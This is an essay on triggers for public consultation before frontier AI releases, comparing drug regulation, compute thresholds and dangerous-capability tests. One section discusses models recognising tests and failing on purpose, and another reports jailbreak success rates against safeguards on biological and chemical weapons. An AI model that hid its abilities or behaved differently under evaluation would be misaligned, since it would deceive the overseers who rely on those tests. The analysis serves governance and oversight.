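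FDA committees met more often in 2026. In July, one voted on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Another narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of good evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). So an open meeting does not guarantee sound advice. On 30 September, the FDA began recruiting more experts and consumer representatives for its committees (FDA, 2026).

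A novelty trigger for AI could apply to the first release of a model with a dangerous ability that no released model has. Officials would have to consult the public or explain why not, and they should publish any explanation early enough for people to challenge it. They should also have less freedom than the FDA to skip the consultation, at least for the most serious abilities. The FDA approved 48 new drugs in 2019, so holding a meeting on each one would be a lot of work, but far fewer AI models would meet the trigger.

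### Consultation when nobody can consent

Someone bleeding to death after a car crash can't agree to take part in a trial. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, which dates from 1996, lets researchers enrol such people without consent under strict conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the experimental treatment must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and there must be no reasonable way to identify the patients in advance.

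Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where the patients will come from. Before the trial starts, they must tell those communities about the plan, its risks and its expected benefits. Afterwards, they must publish the results. If a review board refuses to approve the trial, the company must tell the FDA and any other boards considering it, so it can't quietly look for a more lenient board.

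The best-known dispute under this rule concerned PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from expired human blood. In March 2003, the FDA allowed a trial on 720 badly injured patients, according to The Scientist's *Controversial blood trial continues*. Ambulance crews gave half of them PolyHeme and the other half salt water, because ambulances did not carry blood. At the hospital, the salt water group received donated blood, while the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours or until they had received six units.

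*Blood substitute study raises consent questions* describes how the researchers visited several community groups in Denver, where they gave a 20-minute talk, answered questions for another 15 to 20 minutes and handed out an anonymous survey. They also placed notices in local publications. Anyone who wanted to refuse in advance could wear a light-blue wristband saying so, but only people who had heard of the trial would know to ask for one, and a driver passing through town probably would not have heard of it.

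Critics objected most to the hospital stage. Ambulances had no blood, so a substitute might have saved lives there. But the trial also withheld donated blood, an established treatment, from half the patients once they reached a hospital, where it was available. The median journey to hospital took only 26 minutes, according to *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, a review of blood substitutes. UPI (2006) reported that a federal agency that protects research subjects had "urgent ethical concerns". In a letter to the FDA, Senator Charles Grassley (2006) noted that four of the 31 participating institutions had stopped recruiting patients by 10 March 2006.

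The trial enrolled its patients, but PolyHeme missed its target for deaths within 30 days. The FDA refused to approve it in May 2009, as *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023) recounts, and Northfield filed for bankruptcy. Researchers run trials because they don't know the result, so the failure doesn't prove that the trial was unethical. Another trial under the same exception gave plasma to patients in air ambulances, and plasma has been shown to improve survival in people at risk of fatal bleeding, according to *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*.

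Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes consultation as a process in which the community in essence "consents". The review board hears the community's views but makes the decision itself, so this is not literally consent. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of public attitudes, adds that regulators never clearly defined the purpose of the consultation.

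People whom an AI model might harm also cannot consent beforehand. Nobody can identify the victims of a future cyberattack in advance, so consulting representatives is the nearest substitute for their consent. But the emergency rule also requires a prospect of direct benefit to the patient, and a hospital that loses its records to an attacker may have gained nothing from the model. Researchers who want to skip consent must consult the community and meet all the rule's other conditions. By this standard, a developer would owe people at least a public consultation about a dangerous model, and would still have to make the model safe.

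### Britain's consultation on mitochondrial donation

The United Kingdom consulted the public on mitochondrial donation as a class of treatments before allowing any of them. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own, through which a mother can pass on serious diseases. Doctors combine the parents' main DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, so the child has DNA from three people. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children. British law prohibited the treatment unless Parliament approved regulations to allow it.

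The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the British fertility regulator, ran a consultation from September to December 2012. It surveyed a representative sample of about 1,000 people, held workshops where about 30 people met twice to learn about and discuss the subject, and received more than 1,800 responses to an open questionnaire. It also held public meetings and a small patient focus group. People who chose to fill in the questionnaire were more hostile to the treatment than those in the survey and workshops. In March 2013, the regulator told the government that there was general support for the treatment if it was safe enough and properly regulated. A separate panel of scientists assessed its safety.

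The government then consulted on draft regulations in 2014. The House of Commons approved them by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48 three weeks later, nearly two and a half years after the first consultation opened. The regulator licensed the first clinic in 2017 and must approve each patient's treatment separately.

The public and Parliament settled whether to allow the treatment, and specialists decide individual cases. A similar division of labour would suit AI, but the same timetable would be too slow. Britain could take two and a half years because no clinic there could legally start early, whereas AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Lawmakers would have to start the consultation well before any model had the ability in question, or do it much faster. The 2012 consultation itself took about three months, and later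 steps took most of the time.

### An FDA for AI

Several people have proposed licensing AI models as the FDA licenses drugs. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that same year. In 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett suggested an approach like the FDA's, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. President Trump's June order created no compulsory licence, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a future licensing agency would need a benchmark like the one the order set up.

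*Certified Safe* works out such a system in detail, based mainly on how new aircraft are approved. A developer would need permission to begin a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. Afterwards, the regulator would check the results and specify how the developer could deploy the model. Few models would be large enough to need approval, so a small agency might be enough.

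The public could comment on the list of requirements while training was under way, so a 30-day comment period would often not delay the release.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised doubts about the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that drug-style approval, applied simply, would fit frontier AI badly:

- It is hard to define the product. A drug company must list everything in its pill, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
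- Regulators are deeply uncertain about the possible harms. They may not know what to test for, let alone how likely it is.
- The harm can spread to people who never used the model.
- One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so it is unclear who should apply for approval.

Carpenter and Ezell didn't reject approval altogether. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems. The law can partly solve the first problem by requiring a new assessment after major changes, as the FRONTIER Act would. Uncertainty about harms is harder to resolve, and *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of safety requirements for a frontier model.

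For a drug, the list can be short because the company states what the drug is for. PolyHeme was for people losing blood, and researchers could count how many trial patients died within 30 days. A general-purpose model has no single use and no comparable endpoint. Testers can measure whether it helps novices with one step towards a biological weapon, but they would learn little from a good result about whether it helps with cyberattacks.

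Drug regulators also weigh risks and benefits that mostly fall on the same person. A cancer patient may reasonably accept severe side effects for a chance of living longer, and can refuse the drug. The victims of an AI-enabled attack may not have benefited from the AI or had any chance to refuse the risk.

Finally, limiting the number of users protects people much less with AI models than with drug trials. A phase 1 trial with 20 volunteers can seriously harm about 20 people, but if a developer gives a model to 20 partners, a single careless or malicious one could use it to disrupt hospitals that treat thousands. The safety of staged access therefore depends more on who the partners are and how closely the developer monitors them than on how many there are.

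## Training compute as a trigger

Since a general-purpose model has no single use to test, lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, a figure every model has. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

### Six operations per parameter per token

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, mostly its weights. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training algorithm works out how to correct it. The total is therefore roughly:

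training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of California's threshold of 10^26.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for some large models that use all their parameters on every token. A company can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Running at half their top speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 56 days to train the example model and nearly eight months to reach 10^26 operations.

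The guidelines count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private training data, even if the company throws most of that data away. They exclude compute used for safety tests and failed experiments.

### What the laws require above the line

The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of finding out that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be well before training ends.

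A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission regards good safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk, so they are not enough to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

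The AI Act's compute threshold was still at its original figure on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, although the act requires the Commission to update it when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

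American lawmakers have mostly chosen a line ten times higher.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Published safety information, incident reports | In force |
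| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10^26 | A published report on each new model, incident reports, more duties for the biggest spenders | Bill in the House of Representatives |

None of these laws makes a company consult the public before a release. The 2023 order made developers and the operators of very large computing clusters report to the government. SB 53 makes companies disclose more to the public. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk but requires them to publish evidence, which government bodies can check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, SB 53 applies to a developer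 that intends to use enough compute, so a company can come under it before training is complete.

The FRONTIER Act uses compute to decide which developers it covers, and revenue and spending to decide which of them need audits. The House bill would let an official raise the compute threshold after notice and comment, but never lower it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

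The public can therefore have some say in where thresholds are set, if not in what happens when a model crosses them. The European Commission took comments on its guidelines for a month in 2025, including on a much lower threshold above which a model normally counts as general-purpose. It then changed its proposed figure to 10^23 because, it said, some of its original examples were research models that the law was not meant to cover.

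### Why lawmakers like compute

Companies have to reserve chips well before a large training run, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that companies share this figure, along with the expected start and end dates, with governments or the public. Rivals could use the information to guess a company's costs and release date, which is a reason to keep some of it confidential. But a consultation that began during training, instead of waiting for test results, could finish before the model was ready.

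A compute threshold also exempts small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs at the time, each only once or twice a year.

Decent evidence also links compute to capability, at least among models of a similar generation. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores alone, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is fairly small for a quantity that varied more than fiftyfold among the models tested, but it would put many models on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch AI also did not use the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the relationship between compute and benchmark scores might be different for them. The evidence is therefore weakest for frontier models, the ones that matter most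 for consultation, because most of them now reason at length before answering.

Supporters also argue that compute is hard to dispute and easy to check, which is true for a company looking at its own records but much less so for anyone else. The laws rely on companies to report their own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical means of verifying them in any of the three jurisdictions it examined. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It considered only nine of these estimates precise, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold.

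Even honest companies can be unsure whether they have crossed a compute threshold. The EU guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25. The company and an official with better records could then reasonably disagree about whether it had any duties. A threshold for public consultation would at least need to require companies to publish their estimates and how they arrived at them.

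### More capability from less compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, for example by filtering the training data more carefully. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three that imply an efficiency gain of roughly three to four times a year. One comes from Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Another is a guess by Dario Amodei. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

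*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns on AI risk, gives a far higher figure. It tracks the least training compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought that the method exaggerates progress but that three times a year is too low.

The difference matters a lot for a threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could reproduce the ability with 10^25 FLOP after about two years. If efficiency instead grows 60-fold each year, this would take less than seven months. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the first model but miss later ones trained with less compute, including any with open weights.

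Distillation, training a small model on a large model's answers, can be quicker still. Suppose the owner of the example model uses it to write 5 trillion tokens, then trains a new 20-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small model takes 6 × 10^23, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24. This is about a quarter of the EU threshold, because the guidelines do not count the compute that trained the large model. The small model would probably be weaker than the large one, but it could keep some of its dangerous abilities. New York's legislature addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from frontier models if they cost enough to train.

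Reinforcement learning is harder to use as a loophole, since the EU, California and the FRONTIER Act all count the compute used for it. But a company can still add a lot of capability with reinforcement learning and stay below the threshold. For example, a company that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model could use the same amount again for reinforcement learning without exceeding 10^26.

These totals exclude computation after training. A user can have a model think for longer, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the EU's rules, the 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary code addressed this. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers at once might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computation while answering.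 A developer could release a model that stayed below every American threshold, then make it much stronger by giving it more time and better tools.

### More models above the line each year

Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more models that few people would worry about. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months, and other companies later reach the same scale.

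xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, or more than one new model a week on average over those three years. The projection for 2030 ranges from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Even 61 models would mean many public consultations. The number of releases would be higher, because Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model.

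A training-compute threshold can miss a small, efficient model with a new dangerous ability while covering a large, ordinary one that is years behind the frontier. Lawmakers cannot correct both errors by moving the threshold, because any change that reduces one makes the other worse.

### A threshold that follows the largest model

One possible fix is to measure each model against the largest one so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a regulator who looks up the largest existing model every three months and, for the next three months, applies extra requirements to any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. Companies would know the threshold in advance, and the number of models covered would grow much more slowly. Epoch AI found that in a typical year only three notable models had more than a tenth of the compute of the largest, and projected 11 in 2030 if past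 trends continued.

But a moving threshold can exempt a model that is still dangerous. If the threshold were a tenth of the compute used by the largest model, and that model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model that used 10^26 would be covered because the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A year later, if the largest model's compute had grown fivefold, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 and an identical model would be exempt. If better algorithms also tripled efficiency during the year, a developer could match a model at the old threshold with a fifteenth of the compute needed to reach the new one. Exempting the later model may be acceptable if the rule is about novelty, since people would already have been consulted about the first such model, but it makes little sense if the rule is about danger, especially if the later model has open weights.

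The regulator would also have to know how much compute was used to train the largest model, which companies often keep secret. If the rule counted unreleased models, a company with a very large one could raise the threshold for all its competitors. If it counted only released models, the threshold would depend on estimates as rough as Epoch AI's, unless companies had to report their training compute.

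The last model the public was consulted about would again be a better baseline. A rule could require consultation whenever a new model used at least ten times as much training compute as that one, which would happen about once every 17 months at the current growth rate. The rule would still not cover improvements that came from better algorithms or longer reasoning.

Any of these figures will need frequent revision. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Congress can put a general definition in a statute and let an agency issue and update a more technical one. A consultation statute could likewise protect the public's right to be heard and leave the figure to regulation, as long as officials could lower the figure as well as raise it.

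### Whom to test and when to consult

Compute works reasonably well as a first filter for deciding which models need testing. The threshold can be fairly low, because a needless test takes a company some time and money, which is tolerable when frontier developers already test their models. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) recommend using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run would place a model in at least a certain category, and tests of its abilities could move it higher. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold is also worth copying, because it lets officials include distilled or unusually efficient models.

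Training compute is a poor choice as the sole trigger for public consultation. A needless consultation can delay a useful model by two months and waste thousands of people's time. The compute figure also gives participants almost nothing to respond to. Someone who learns that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train still does not know whether it can break into a hospital's computers, so they cannot say whether the benefits are worth the risk.

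Training compute also stays the same when a company makes a model more dangerous by changing who can use it or how. A rule based on compute could not distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Mythos 5.2, which has weaker safeguards and is meant for vetted organisations. The figure would not change either if a company published the weights of a model it had previously kept on its own servers.

Officials could still use compute as an early warning. When a company tells them it is about to start a very large training run, they could publish the list of dangerous abilities they plan to test for, ask for comments on it and start recruiting a citizens' assembly. If the finished model has none of those abilities, they could cancel the rest of the consultation and publish the test results that justified doing so.

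## Results of dangerous-capability tests as a trigger

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a much more direct measure than training compute of what the public would want to know about a new model, such as whether it can break into a hospital's computers. Lawmakers could require consultation whenever a model crosses a stated threshold in an evaluation. They could build on the tests and thresholds that frontier developers already use. But the developers wrote those thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they mostly judge the test results themselves.

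### From a feared outcome to a verdict

Testers start with a threat model, which describes how an AI system might help someone cause a specific harm, such as a novice releasing a biological weapon. They then look for the step that stops most people today, because a system that only helps with the easy steps adds little danger. Having volunteers build a weapon would be too dangerous, so testers use safer tasks that need similar skills, such as written questions about laboratory problems. For cyberattacks, they often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

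A test score means little without something to compare it with. Suppose 60 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model's help and half with only a search engine. Twelve of the 30 with the model succeed, compared with six of the 30 without it. That is twice the success rate, but a gap at least this large in the model's favor would occur about 8% of the time even if the model made no difference. The testers have to decide whether this evidence is strong enough and whether the harmless task is enough like the dangerous one, so two honest teams could disagree about whether the same results show that the model has crossed a threshold.

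The comparison also needs a baseline with a fixed date, so that small improvements add up. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A consultation rule could fix its baseline in the same way.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop a new weapon, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

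The same table has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities, and it limited access to Mythos Preview because of them. But a consultation trigger copied from the table would not have applied to the abilities that led to most of the disputes about release in 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. For biology, High covers meaningful help for novices in making known threats, which is close to Anthropic's lower threshold. For cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

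Google DeepMind sets an "early warning" threshold below the level of real concern and decides for itself when a model has crossed it, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview.

The other two companies also decide for themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on rivals' models posing the risk anyway. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards.

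OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this firmer commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. At the lower threshold, it still promises filters, access controls and rewards for people who find ways around them.

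The revision also made the thresholds harder to use as triggers. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), notes that Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This may well be the better way to think about danger, but a rule can't easily require public consultation when an overall assessment reaches a certain point. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

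Anthropic has one trigger based on an increase in capability. It must publish a new risk analysis if it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The baseline moves only when Anthropic publishes an analysis, so several small increases can together trigger a new one. A legislator could adopt this wording, add a public comment period before release, and have someone outside the company decide what "significantly" means. Anthropic must also explain in its regular risk reports whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. That value judgement is central to a release decision, and the company makes it without having to consult the public.

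### Would recent results have triggered a consultation?

Scores on dangerous-capability tests can pass a threshold within months. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. A rule with a threshold of 50% would have required consultation on the second model. A rule based on OpenAI's own High risk level would probably have required it only for a later model, because in December the company still described High as a level that its upcoming models might reach.

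On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. It had drawn this conclusion the night before from expert judgement and tests over the previous few days. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and evaluation, and promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test it.

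A rule requiring consultation when a model "reaches" the Critical level would not have covered Astra, because OpenAI never said the model had reached it. Astra would have been covered if the rule applied whenever a developer cannot rule out that level, and a 30-day comment period starting on the day of the announcement would have ended on 6 September. The second wording would cause more false alarms, but it is better because the biology tests of 2025 were inconclusive too, and requiring proof would reward developers for testing less thoroughly.

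The public would have had little to comment on, though, because OpenAI's announcement contained a definition and a verdict but no test scores. A consultation would have needed at least a description of the tests, their results, and how much uncertainty remained.

Developers also often report the results of biological tests as written judgments. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and acknowledged some uncertainty. Sonnet 5 was also less capable than the company's best models, so a consultation on it would have made little sense. OpenAI's warning about biology was more useful as a trigger. In June 2025, the company announced that its models were approaching the High level, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. A short consultation that started at the time of the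 warning could have been well under way, or even finished, by the launch.

Gray Swan, an outside testing company, publishes numerical biological results that anyone can compare in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tries to trick models into helping with biological weapons, sometimes with a single message and sometimes over a longer conversation, and reports the percentage of attempts that get past the safeguards. In its results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, dated 18 November 2026, 6.2% of attempts did so. On a similar test for chemical weapons, Neon's safeguards failed in 5.7% of attempts and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4%.

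At a failure rate of 6.2%, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 72% chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent. A rule that required consultation above 5% would have applied to Neon. But Gray Swan runs its tests on new releases, and this result is dated the day Neon launched. The consultation would therefore have started too late unless Google had given the testers earlier access.

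The failure rate also measures only how well the safeguards work. A weak model might answer every forbidden question but give useless advice. A trigger would therefore have to combine a result showing that the model has a dangerous ability with one showing that people can access it.

### Hidden abilities and tests that models recognise

A poor result can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. They may have given the model too little time, the wrong tools or badly worded instructions. OpenAI told Axios in 2025 that its models were becoming able to work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks more feasible. A test that stops after an hour could miss an attack that takes a model a day. Testers can reduce this problem by allowing more time and attempts, and by giving the model the tools an attacker would have. They cannot try everything, so a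 consultation rule would need a buffer like Google's.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead, and OpenAI has a system that reads Astra's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but neither precaution can guarantee that a model performed as well as it could.

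A worrying test result is more reliable than a reassuring one, because a model can fail on purpose but can hardly pretend to break into a well-defended system. A result above the threshold should therefore trigger the consultation at once, but a result below it should count only until someone finds better evidence. If a user later discovered an ability the tests had missed, the model would already be public, but officials could still consult people before the developer published the model's weights or loosened its safeguards.

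### Late results and changing safeguards

Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, because they keep improving it until shortly before then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, three days before the government restricted both models. On 11 June the company corrected its description of one result and several figures labelled with the wrong model's name. These mistakes were small, but they suggest that even a careful document benefits from outside readers, who currently see it only after the developer has decided to release the model.

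Anthropic's schedule for outside review could include public consultation. The company would send a risk report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and ask them to publish comments within 30 days, so the process would take about five weeks. If it finished before a release, the public could comment during the same period and read the reviewers' opinions as they did so. But Anthropic currently publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each new model.

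Companies could also gain time by telling officials earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation has published a scenario in which an imaginary company notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Federal examiners who work inside the company already know about the model, and a separate team of specialists comes in to test it. If the tests took two weeks, a month would remain for comments before the company's own staff started using the model. A consultation that early would also cover harm from internal use.

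A model's safeguards can change after testing. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two models' system card, notes that they differ only in their filters, so a test of the underlying model gives the same result for both. Testing Fable with its filters on shows the danger more accurately, but the result no longer holds if someone gets past the filters or Anthropic removes them.

Officials need to test a model without safeguards to learn what would happen if criminals stole it or the developer published its weights, and with safeguards to learn what customers can do with it. If the developer loosened the safeguards, officials would have to repeat only the tests with safeguards, which would keep the cost of small updates down.

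### Who marks the test

Developers are tempted to report that a model falls below a threshold, because reporting that it crosses one may mean months of extra work before launch. A legal duty to consult would make this temptation stronger. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that a company will sometimes report an unwelcome result voluntarily, but OpenAI did not face compulsory consultation for doing so.

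Outside testing is the usual remedy. METR examined Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with one of its own assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments lack features common in older industries, such as independent auditors who make extensive use of confidential information. It proposes assurance levels so that readers know how much an audit can establish. This would help the public a good deal, because "an outside expert tested the model" could mean anything from a few days with a chatbot to months inside the company.

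GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats tests before deployment as one of five main protections, because they inform the conditions of release and the design of safeguards. Other GovAI researchers recommend placing assessors inside companies, where they can examine risks that depend on internal systems.

Anthropic's outside reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic has to use an outside reviewer only if the trust asks for a review, or if a model could largely automate AI research and the public version of Anthropic's report leaves out important information. A model that crossed only the biological thresholds would not automatically get an outside review.

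Outsiders can at least examine what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and included quotations and reasons so that readers could check each score. This is a good way to publish judgements, although a company with an excellent framework can still run a poor test.

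Pressure to make outside testing compulsory grew during 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations before models are used inside or outside a company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor, rather than the developer, could certify that a model had crossed a threshold and so start the public consultation.

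### What the 2026 proposals offer the public

Several proposals would write such tests into law. The first, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would assess a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and could recommend improvements but not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Later versions would need a new evaluation only above a stated threshold.

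The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique with the same title, objects that many necessary tools do not exist yet, including the evaluation methods and a group of certified assessors. It adds that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, because an understaffed agency would keep missing its deadlines. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

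OpenAI uses "democratic" to mean that elected governments should make the rules. Ordinary people would have no part in a release decision, but the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. This is close to the reasoned answer that a consultation requires, except that the developer would be answering an agency rather than the public. Congress could turn the process into a consultation by requiring the developer to publish the findings a month before release and to answer the public's main objections too.

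In the June essay, which accompanied a legislative proposal from Anthropic, Amodei went further and proposed compulsory tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research that could speed up the other three. The threshold would determine only which models are tested. A government agency or approved private organisations would run the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

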